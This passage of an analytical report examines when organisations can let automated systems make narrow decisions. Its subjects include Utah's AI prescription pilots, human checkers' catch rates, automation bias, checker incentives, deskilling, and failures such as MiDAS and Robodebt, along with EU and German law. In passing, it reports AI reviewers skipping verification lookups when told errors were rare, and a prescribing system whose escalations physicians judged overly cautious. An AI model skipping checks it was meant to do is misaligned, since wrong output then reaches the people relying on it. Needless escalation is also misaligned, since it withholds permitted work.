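In the other 28% of cases the system didn't recommend renewal. Physicians judged 31% of its clinical escalations overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would save physicians' time but also change the error rate that the first phase was meant to measure. The agreement sets the length of each phase by the number of patients, so if Doctronic changed the system substantially late in the first phase, physicians might have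 reviewed few cases from the version that goes on to issue prescriptions by itself. Doctronic should restart the count after such a change.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and no disagreement between the AI system and a physician that Doctronic rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". This is weak evidence about unsupervised renewals, because a clinician still had to authorise every prescription. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits yet. In April the state's medical licensing board, which had learned of the pilot only after it went live, called for the pilot's immediate suspension. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state kept the programme but dropped two drugs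 from the list.

Utah has since used similar review phases for other systems. In a pilot that began in October, a system made by Nolla Health prescribes eight topical acne treatments. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, review those for the next 400 in weekly batches afterwards, and then review at least 10% each month. Lighter checking makes sense here because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Another company, August AI, will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, and Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that review will again take place before prescriptions are issued at first, and afterwards later on. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI will start with lower-risk drugs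 from a list sorted by risk, and that outside evaluators will assess the programme. Both measures address the main weaknesses of the Doctronic agreement.

### Random checks on German tax assessments

German law requires random human checks of tax returns. According to the chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a law in force since January 1, 2017 allows fully automated tax assessments, supported by a risk management system that selects returns for an official to check by hand. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the German state audit office Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, describes how the system flags returns with, for example, an item the taxpayer has never declared before or a figure far from last year's. If the system flags nothing, the tax office can issue the assessment without an official seeing what the return contains.

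Officials normally review only the points that the filter flags. But section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code also requires the tax office to select a sufficient number of returns at random for officials to examine in full. Without these examinations, the office would have no way to estimate how many errors the filter misses. The same section requires regular reviews of whether the system is meeting its aims.

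The code doesn't specify how many returns are enough. If 5% of the unflagged returns contained a significant error, about 1,825 full examinations would measure that rate to within one percentage point, whether the office handled a hundred thousand returns or ten million. Random selection also discourages cheating, because a taxpayer who worked out how to avoid a flag, even though the authorities keep the filter's details secret, would still face some chance of a full examination.

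## Do human checkers catch the machine's errors?

The rail operator's plan assumed that a clerk who reads the system's decisions corrects 60% of the wrong ones. If the clerk corrected only 30%, the system would have to get more than 20% of claims wrong, rather than more than 10%, for reading every decision to be worth the cost. Some experiments have found catch rates well below 60%, even among professionals.

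### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. A clerk makes the first kind of error by confirming a wrong refusal, and the second by overlooking an altered ticket because the system raised no warning.

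Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect in 2023 by giving radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, some of them deliberately wrong. *The Institutional Window* (2026) reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. At the inexperienced readers' catch rate of about 20%, reading every claim would pay for the rail operator only if the system got more than 30% of them wrong. These drops overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because the comparison is with readers who were given right ones. Readers with no suggestion would also have made some mistakes.

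In a trial reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), wrong advice from a language model also misled physicians, even though they had training in AI literacy. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

Diagnosis is harder than most narrow decisions, but the problem also appears in simple clerical work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct wrong figures as well as flag them caught fewer than those who only had to flag them. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who favoured it, and attitude to AI predicted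 performance better than age or any other demographic factor.

The rail operator could easily make the same mistake. If a clerk can confirm a decision with one click but has to write a paragraph to overturn it, the form discourages corrections. The operator wants written reasons for overrides because they reveal missing facts, but it should let the clerk correct the decision first and then choose a reason from a short list.

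### Errors are easier to miss when they are rare

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images like those from a baggage scanner. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. When tools were rare, the volunteers learned to expect none and stopped looking sooner.

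Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms with known cancers into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of those cancers, compared with 12% when half the mammograms in a session showed cancer.

These percentages may not apply to a claims clerk, who reads documents instead of searching images. But errors are rare in the clerk's work too, since 19 out of 20 of the system's decisions are right. If a better model cuts the error rate from 5% to 1%, the clerk may catch a smaller share of the errors than was measured with the old model.

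How thoroughly checkers look for errors also depends on how many they expect. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with AI reviewers, some of whom were given a false error rate for the drafts they were checking. Reviewers who were told the rate was 3% when it was really 30% looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Reviewers who knew the true rate always looked something up, and no wrong figure reached the client. The rail operator should therefore tell clerks that the system gets 40% of the hardest claims wrong, rather than quote its 5% average.

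### Less effort beside a better system

People may also check less because they reasonably expect a good system to be right. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and judged whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. Dell'Acqua had the applicants' real test results. Some recruiters worked alone. Others had an algorithm that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and knew which one they had.

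Recruiters with the 75% algorithm spent more time on each application than those with the 85% algorithm, and followed the advice less often. They were also more accurate on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but the difference in how many decisions they got right wasn't statistically significant.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the published results that recruiters working alone were right 72.3% of the time, compared with 75.4% for those with the weaker algorithm and 74.4% for those with the stronger one. The stronger algorithm would have been right 85% of the time on its own. Collins concludes that the recruiters should have been removed from the task, and doubts that the difference between the two assisted groups would replicate, because the significant result only just passed the usual threshold.

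Collins's figures also show that checking can introduce errors, which a catch rate doesn't measure. For accuracy to fall from 85% to 74.4%, recruiters must have overturned at least one in eight of the algorithm's correct recommendations, and more if they also caught some errors. An operator whose clerks did the same would lose far more than it gained. The evidence that checkers put in less effort is stronger, and it agrees with the fact-checking experiment, in which Agarwal and colleagues found that people spent less time on a statement when the model was confident.

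### The price of attention

An organisation could try to pay people to stay alert. Suppose that reading a claim carefully, instead of skimming it, costs the clerk effort worth k (a cost here, not the catch rate), and that the system is wrong with probability p. Suppose also that careful reading finds every error and skimming finds none. If the clerk receives a reward R for each error found, care brings an average gain of p × R, so the clerk will be careful only if

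R ≥ k / p.

If k is 30 cents, the reward has to be at least $6 when the system gets 5% of claims wrong, $30 at 1% and $300 at 0.1%. The average cost stays at 30 cents a claim, because the operator pays a larger reward less often.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School study a costlier arrangement, in which pay depends on the accuracy of the final result. A clerk who is paid for every correct decision also gets paid for doing nothing when the system was right. With a 5% error rate, careful reading raises the chance of payment only from 95% to 100%, so the payment has to be at least $0.30 / 0.05, or $6. The operator pays this on every claim, which is as much as it costs to have a clerk decide the claim from scratch. At a 1% error rate, the minimum would be $30 a claim.

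Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm may respond by delaying the better system, by using it without a checker and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The firm does better if the system's weaknesses are predictable, because people can then focus on the cases where it is likely to fail.

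Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that as the machine's error rate p approaches zero, the required pay grows without limit under any rule based only on the accuracy of the final output, including random spot checks and comparisons with colleagues. But the minimum they prove for all such rules rises only with the logarithm of 1/p. If the error rate fell from 5% to 0.1%, that minimum would rise by a factor of about 2.3 for a checker who is indifferent to risk, while a fixed payment per correct decision would have to rise by a factor of 50.

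The paradox hardly affects a decision with a $40 loss per error, because reading every claim stops being worth the money long before the rewards become very large. It matters when errors are rare and very harmful, as with a dangerous prescription. Paying checkers for each confirmed correction keeps total pay from growing, but when errors are very rare, each reward would have to be very large, which gives checkers a reason to dispute correct decisions.

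People may not respond to such payments as reliably as the theory assumes. Bonuses had no consistent effect in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters put in less effort when they worked with the better algorithm, despite a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that bonuses that varied with the AI's confidence improved the joint results of people and AI. But these bonuses also increased mental load, reduced the number of tasks completed, and sometimes led people to reject advice from an AI that was better than they were.

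### Similar workers, opposite habits

An average catch rate can hide large differences between checkers. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, accept the system's output unread, or check it first. In the model, more checking effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns. The worker weighs success against effort, but a failure hurts the organisation more than it hurts the worker.

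In the team's illustrative example, workers get 75% of tasks right by hand and the system gets 65%. The table applies the example's formulas to three workers who find manual work equally burdensome and differ only in how well they check.

| Errors the worker would catch at full effort | Worker's best choice | Errors actually caught | Tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | Do everything by hand | – | 75% |
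| 34% | Delegate everything, check with moderate effort | 23% | 71% |
| 67% | Delegate everything, check with more effort | 61% | 81% |

The workers at 32% and 34% are almost equally good at checking, but the worker at 32% never uses the system and the worker at 34% always does. Each delegated task brings a worker the same gain or loss, so once delegating one task is slightly better than doing it by hand, delegating all of them is too. The worker at 34% saves enough effort to tolerate a few more failures, but the organisation ends up worse off. Some slower workers accept all of the system's output without reading it, and their success rate falls to the system's 65%.

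A better system can make this worse. As it improves, workers who check badly suddenly start to delegate tasks they used to do more accurately by hand than the system does. Nobody in the model is biased or careless, so training people about automation bias wouldn't solve the problem. Huang and colleagues find that the change becomes gradual if costs rise as workers delegate more, but the gains and losses remain. An office can prevent the sudden change by setting which claims its clerks read and which they decide.

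The team illustrates the model with real data from one clinician, who read 38 chest X-rays with and without AI. A reading counted as correct only if it matched the experts' on all 14 possible findings. The clinician got 17 cases right alone and 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 14 right. Using the AI cut the clinician's time per case by about a third. The model estimates a catch rate of only 9% from these figures, but a difference of one or two cases would change that rate greatly, and the team doesn't present the exercise as a test of its theory.

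### Is human checking the limit on automation?

If careful checking is expensive and people differ so much in how well they do it, the supply of good checkers could limit how much work machines can take over. Catalini and colleagues argue that people's capacity to verify work is now the binding limit on growth, because machines can produce more than people can check. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) describes the time a check takes as "fixed by biology". Catalini's team places work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify in a "Runaway Risk Zone", where firms still have reason to use the machine's output.

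This is a theoretical model, so its conclusion depends on its premises. The premise that automation keeps getting cheaper fits the recent price cuts for language models. The premise about verification is weaker for narrow decisions, because even if each check takes a fixed amount of time, the number of checks can vary, and the sample used to measure an error rate doesn't have to grow with the number of decisions.

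AI can also do some of the checking. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, the AI system determined which mammograms needed a second radiologist. Sánchez describes a system that goes further, screening people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reading the images. In a trial with 900 people, it found 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, meeting preset targets. People verified that system by testing it on a sample rather than having a specialist check every later patient.

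Machines that check other machines also have weaknesses, as when the AI reviewers skipped their lookups. It still takes people or real-world outcomes to show whether the checking system works. The claim by Catalini and colleagues is more convincing for long tasks done by AI agents, where each result is different and a sample of past results is a poor guide to the next one.

### Loss of skill among checkers

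A checker who rarely decides a case alone may gradually lose the ability to do so. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight suspicious growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it afterwards.

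The fall of six percentage points has a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the study compared two periods without assigning doctors or patients at random. The patients may have differed between the periods, and critics noted that the doctors were also performing more colonoscopies in the later one. Sánchez, whose literature search ran to August 2026, found only this one before-and-after study and treats its result as a signal rather than an established effect.

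The study also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, a similar system raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Lost skill can harm patients when the system is unavailable, or when the doctor has to notice what it missed.

*The Institutional Window* models how much practice people need to keep their skill. Let h be the share of cases that they work on actively, π the system's failure rate, φ the rate at which they learn from its failures, and γ the rate at which skill fades on the remaining cases. Skill holds steady if h is at least

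γ / (φπ + γ).

If φ is ten times γ, people have to work on 33% of cases when the system fails on 20% of them, and on 91% when it fails on 1%. A more reliable system therefore seems to require more human practice, which would cancel most of its saving.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from the system's failures. The paper finds that if people also learn something from checking correct output, the required share still rises as the system improves. But if they learn half as much from a correct case as from a failure, the share rises only from about 14% to 17% in the same example. A clerk who decides a claim without seeing the system's answer gets practice whether or not the system was right, so a modest share of such claims could be enough. The operator's quarterly samples already provide some.

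### What raises the catch rate?

Planting errors is the only one of these remedies that also shows how many errors clerks miss. The operator gives clerks some decisions that it knows to be wrong, counts how many they correct, and withdraws any they miss before those decisions reach passengers. With about 370 planted errors, the operator could measure a catch rate of 60% to within five percentage points, for under $900 in reading time. To get the same precision from the system's own errors, at an error rate of 5%, it would have to establish the right answer to about 7,400 claims.

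Planted errors can also solve the problem of rewards. If a share ρ of the decisions are planted errors and the clerk earns a bonus for each one corrected, a bonus of k / ρ is enough to cover k, the clerk's effort cost of checking one decision. With 2% planted and an effort cost of 30 cents, that is $15, however rarely the system itself fails. Yin and colleagues propose this scheme, and in their simulations it cut the budget needed for a given precision by 70% to 80%. Their simulated workers respond to bonuses exactly as the theory assumes, so the result doesn't show that real clerks would.

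Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. *Counting the Bandages* cites evidence that artificial defects can make detection look better than it is. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the system made and people later corrected. The operator could take these from its silent run.

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer has better support. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. It is expensive because the clerk has to do the whole job. For it to cost less than just reading the system's decisions on the operator's hardest claims, seeing the system's answer afterwards would have to help clerks cut their own error rate from 10% to below 7%. On routine claims, it would remove most of the saving from delegation.

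Checkers also need a way to verify an answer without relying on the system's explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to confirm independently, and that explanations don't reliably prevent this and can increase trust in wrong answers. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations do help when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. The operator should therefore show the ticket, the rule and the train's recorded arrival time beside each decision, instead of a written justification. This recommendation is based on how people behaved in other tasks, but a claims office could test it cheaply by planting errors.

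The evidence for limiting cases per hour is also indirect. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people stayed closer to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a tight time limit can rule out careful checking and make workers more likely to accept output unread. Neither result establishes how many cases an hour is too many.

The operator can at least calculate how much a slower pace must raise the catch rate to cover its cost. One more minute on each claim costs $0.60. With a 5% error rate and a loss of $40 per error, the extra minute pays for itself only if the catch rate rises by 30 percentage points, which is a lot to expect. On the hardest claims, where the system is wrong 40% of the time, a rise of about four points would be enough.

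## Which decisions should stay with people even when the machine is cheaper?

Since human checkers often miss the machine's errors, accuracy alone is a weak reason to keep a person in every decision. Critics of automation give other reasons, some of which would apply even if the machine made fewer mistakes than people.

### Who gets the saving and who bears the errors

Suppose the rail operator bears only $5 of the $40 loss from each error, and passengers bear the rest. A clerk's decision then costs the operator $6.20, including its share of the loss from errors. The system would cost it $5.05 per decision even if every decision were wrong. A manager who looked only at the operator's accounts would have no reason to test the system.

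The cost rule avoids this by counting everyone's losses in L. It is a version of a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, under which a change is an improvement if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still be better off. The test doesn't require them to pay. The rail operator could afford to, since $40 for each of the system's 5,000 wrong decisions comes to $200,000 a year, and the operator saves $551,000 on labour after paying for its quarterly samples. But it can only compensate people it knows about, and it never learns of passengers who accept a wrong refusal.

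Arguments from efficiency rely on adding up small benefits to many people, and some philosophers reject that reasoning. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician in a television station who is suffering painful electric shocks and can't be rescued without interrupting a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon holds that we should rescue the technician however large the audience is, because small benefits to many people can't add up to justify a severe harm to one.

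The best reply is that people accept small risks of serious harm, for example by driving, because they also get the benefit. This reasoning applies reasonably well to rail passengers, who may claim several times a year and get their money sooner. It applies badly to welfare, because taxpayers get the saving while claimants take nearly all of the risk, and a wrong decision can leave someone unable to pay the rent.

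### Reasons and someone to answer for them

A passenger whose claim is rejected will want to know why, and who can correct the decision. A language model can write a fluent explanation, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

Clerks also make up reasons afterwards, and a passenger can challenge a refusal without knowing how anyone reached it. A passenger who is told "Your train was 52 minutes late and the rules require 60" can check both the delay and the rule. If the operator keeps the input, instructions and model version for each claim, it will have a better record than a clerk's memory of the decision.

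The organisation can also be held responsible when no employee made the decision. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 because its website chatbot had given the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this.

An appeal to someone with the authority to reverse the decision is therefore a large part of what the passenger is owed. Even if 15% of refused passengers appealed, hearing them all would cost the rail operator only about a tenth of what it gains from delegation. But appeals only help people who know they can make one. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* cites a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know of their right to human intervention in automated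 decisions.

In Lubars and Tan's survey, respondents were more willing to hand over a task when they trusted the machine more, but their willingness had no strong relation to how much they needed to understand its reasoning. They were thinking of tasks they would do themselves or ask somebody else to do, so the finding may not apply to decisions made about them. Someone who doesn't care how a machine books their travel may still expect an explanation when one stops their benefits.

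### Discretion

Rules can't anticipate every case. Suppose passengers have 28 days to claim, and someone who spent those weeks in hospital files on day 40. The rules support a refusal, so a test against the rules would count it as correct. A clerk might pay anyway, or ask a supervisor whether the deadline was meant for such a case. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that police officers, teachers and welfare workers in effect make policy through judgements like this, because written rules don't settle the cases in front of them.

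Discretion also allows favouritism. Two passengers with the same hospital letter may get different answers from different clerks, and a manager will struggle to show that either clerk was wrong. The operator can keep much of the benefit by telling passengers they can ask for an exception and sending every request to a person. If 2% of passengers ask, this costs $12,000 a year.

That remedy fails when nearly every case needs judgement. In a dispute over where a child should live, a court could apply a written standard such as "the parent with the higher income" without error, but only by ignoring most of what matters. Delegation can also slow the improvement of the rules. Clerks who decide claims every day notice when a rule produces bad results, and once they stop deciding claims, somebody else has to look for those results on purpose.

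### Predictions about people

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue that "predictive optimisation" fails by its developers' own standards of accuracy, efficiency and fairness. They use the term for systems in which machine learning predicts something about an individual's future and the prediction determines how an organisation treats that person. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages for examples and studied eight closely, including tools used in bail, hiring and child protection.

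One of their criticisms is that a good prediction doesn't determine the right decision. An algorithm may correctly identify defendants who will miss a court date, but it doesn't follow that a judge should jail them. Text-message reminders are one alternative, and in New York they reduced missed court dates for minor offences by a fifth or more.

Another objection is that developers predict what they can measure, which may not be what matters. One of the eight tools chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that the tool underestimated the needs of Black patients, because the health system had spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Selecting by health instead of cost would have raised the Black share of those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The four researchers also object that people can't easily contest a prediction,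 since nobody can prove what they won't do next year. They want developers to have to show that a system isn't harmful.

But human decisions may be slower, less consistent and no more accountable. A judge who sets bail is also predicting, and in the New York study by Kleinberg and colleagues an algorithm predicted better. A defendant can't contest a judge's hunch any more easily than a risk score. The strength of the critique therefore depends on what the organisation would do instead. If a person would make the same prediction, most of the objections apply to that person too. If the organisation could avoid predicting, say by sending everyone a reminder or helping everyone below a fixed income, the objections are a strong argument for doing so.

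Most of the critique doesn't apply to a delay claim, because a train's arrival time is a fact about the past. It would apply if the operator started refusing claims from passengers whom a model rated as likely to commit fraud.

### Work and the gym

Making decisions also trains the person who makes them. In *Should You Use AI for a Task?*, a July 2026 essay, the security expert Bruce Schneier explains this with a distinction he credits to the AI researcher Daniel Miessler. People should use a forklift to move heavy things at work, but using one at the gym would defeat the purpose, because they lift weights there to get stronger. Schneier likewise assigns policy memos to train his students, not because the world needs more memos. AI suits tasks that have to be done but where "no one cares how", provided it does them reliably and its mistakes are few and correctable.

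A passenger needs a delay claim decided, but a trainee clerk can also learn from deciding it. The operator can let the system decide claims first, then give them to trainees as practice and compare the answers. At $6 a claim, 500 practice claims cost $3,000 per trainee, and the training is worth paying for. Because clerks can practice this way, the need to train them is a poor reason to make 100,000 passengers wait for a clerk.

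Practice cases are a weaker substitute for real ones when people learn from the consequences of their decisions. A young doctor who treats a patient sees over several weeks whether the diagnosis was right, and may remember that patient for years. Schneier's condition that nobody cares how the task gets done also excludes decisions that don't serve as training. For example, a person accused of fraud by an agency cares how the agency reached that conclusion.

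### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system cost about $47 million, and the agency cut around 400 jobs, roughly a third of its staff. Assuming each job cost $70,000 a year, the cuts saved about $28 million a year.

Agency staff had previously investigated mismatches between a claimant's records and an employer's before finding fraud. MiDAS made that decision by itself. Employers reported wages by the quarter, so the system could spread them evenly across the weeks and then treat someone who had truthfully reported no pay in some weeks as hiding income. It sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If they didn't reply within about ten days, it recorded fraud. The agency could then demand the benefits back with a penalty of four times the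 amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency stopped these unsupervised decisions in 2015 and later reviewed them. Of the 40,195 fraud findings MiDAS had made alone, 85% were wrong. In an earlier review of 22,427 of these findings, 93% were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap doesn't measure exactly what the staff contributed, but their involvement clearly wasn't enough to make the findings reliable.

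Michigan refunded about $21 million and agreed in 2022 to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. At the assumed labour cost, one year of the job cuts saved more than the settlement. A government that looked only at its own budget might have thought the project a success, even though people had lost wages and tax refunds and some had gone bankrupt.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's government made a similar mistake with Robodebt, part of a package to recover overpaid welfare. In its 2015 budget, the government expected the package to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Officers had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year between welfare and tax records, and could ask employers for payslips. From 2016 an automated system sent as many as 20,000 notices a week, and recipients had to prove what they had earned, sometimes years earlier.

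If they couldn't, the system divided their annual income by 26 and used the result as their income for every fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six months. The system would record them as earning A$1,000 a fortnight all year, including the 13 fortnights in which they earned nothing, and demand repayment of benefits they were entitled to. Their annual income was recorded correctly, but the decision depended on their income in each fortnight, which an annual total doesn't show.

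Early in the scheme, ministers acknowledged that about one in five people who received a first letter owed nothing, and presented this as the process working as intended. The other four-fifths didn't all owe money either, because many of their debts also came from averaging. In 2019 the government conceded in court that it couldn't lawfully base a debt on averaged income alone. A judge later found that the government had raised at least A$1.76 billion of unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,000 each.

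The government repaid roughly A$750 million, settled a class action for A$112 million, and in September 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to figures given to the commission, the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million.

Neither system used a modern AI model, and Robodebt's central calculation was simple enough to fit in one spreadsheet cell. A current language model could identify irregular work from a person's payslips. If the payslips weren't in its input, its output would still be a guess, and the letter presenting that guess could be much more convincing.

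The incentives also carry over. Both governments treated silence as evidence against the person and initially counted money from wrong decisions as a gain, so a higher error rate made the results look better. An ordinary test would have exposed the errors. At Michigan's error rate of 85%, an official who investigated 20 cases could have expected to find 17 wrong.

Both systems are evidence that an organisation may not look for errors when other people bear the consequences, which is a reason to have limits that don't depend on the organisation's own figures. They aren't evidence against deciding by efficiency when the figures are right, because both would have failed the cost rule if their costs had been measured honestly. Putting an officer back in the process wouldn't have been enough, because an officer who applied the same average would have produced the same debt.

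### Article 22 and the Uber fine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

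Saying that a system only assists a person may not exempt it from rules on automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty under the article. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). *Automated decisions* (2026), from CNIL, the French regulator that received the drivers' original complaint, cites a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about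 how the decisions worked.

Uber disputes part of this and is appealing. NDTV Profit's *Uber Faces $966-Million Fine For Suspending Drivers Through Automated Systems* reports that Uber says it never permanently deactivated drivers without human review and has since changed its practices. Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία* adds that Uber considers the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number leaves out other years and the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which also stopped drivers from earning.

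The €825 million fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, less than half the legal maximum of 4%. It may be reduced, since PPC Land reports that close to 40% of the GDPR fines announced so far, by value, have been annulled or are under challenge. Even so, at €40 an hour, the full amount would pay for about 20 million hours of human review.

The reviewers would have needed real power to change the decision. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes an earlier Dutch case in which four Uber drivers challenged their deactivations for suspected fraud. The court found that Uber hadn't shown meaningful human intervention in three of the deactivations. Uber had not heard those drivers, and it couldn't show that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

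A rail operator in the EU should assume that the article covers refusals of compensation that passengers are legally entitled to. It would struggle to argue that automation is necessary for the contract when clerks have decided the same claims for years. The operator faces much less legal risk if the system can approve claims but not refuse them, because a passenger who is paid in full has nothing to contest.

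### The proposed change to Article 22

EU legislators may now change the "necessary" requirement in Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which would let an organisation automate a decision for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

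Member states have partly agreed with that objection. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), from April, explains a compromise in which the article is still a prohibition with limited exemptions, and the easier test for contracts remains in an explanatory recital. The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, adds that an organisation choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

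The change could matter a good deal to workers. In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed amendments to earlier cases and concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position. It could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even though people could have done the job. But it would still have had to inform the drivers and give them a way to contest the decision.

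None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can start only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, as the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* explains. As of early December 2026, organisations must therefore still follow the existing Article 22.

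### "Narrow procedural task" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only "a narrow procedural task". The Act's recitals give examples of such tasks, including turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicate applications.

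The exemption for procedural tasks covers much less than the full range of narrow decisions. Checking whether an applicant's income is below the limit for a benefit is hardly procedural, because it determines whether the applicant gets the money. Sorting the applicant's payslips by month is probably procedural. The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people, however small its task.

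A company that relies on the exemption has to document its reasons. The Commission missed the Act's February 2, 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines with practical examples. An amendment adopted in the summer postponed the duties for systems on the list until December 2027. A rail company's compensation claims aren't on the list, so the operator's main constraint in the EU is Article 22.

### Discretion in German law

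Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Officials have discretion when they may choose what to do once the legal conditions are met, as when a statute says an authority "may" grant an extension. They have a margin of assessment when they have latitude in judging whether the conditions are met, as when examiners grade an essay.

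Whether the ban applies doesn't depend on the size of the stakes. An authority with a legal basis could automate a large payment that follows from fixed rules, but not a small one that it "may" make in cases of hardship. The ban covers approvals as well as refusals, so an authority can't avoid it by automating only one of the two. Because the ban is an ordinary statute, the legislature can make exceptions in other laws. Tax assessments have their own rules, including the random human checks.

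### Insurance denials in the United States

Several American states let health insurers use software to approve treatment but require a person to review denials based on medical necessity. Under Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, an insurer's medical director must review each of these denials individually. The director must use independent medical judgement and can't rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, reserves such denials for a physician or another qualified health professional.

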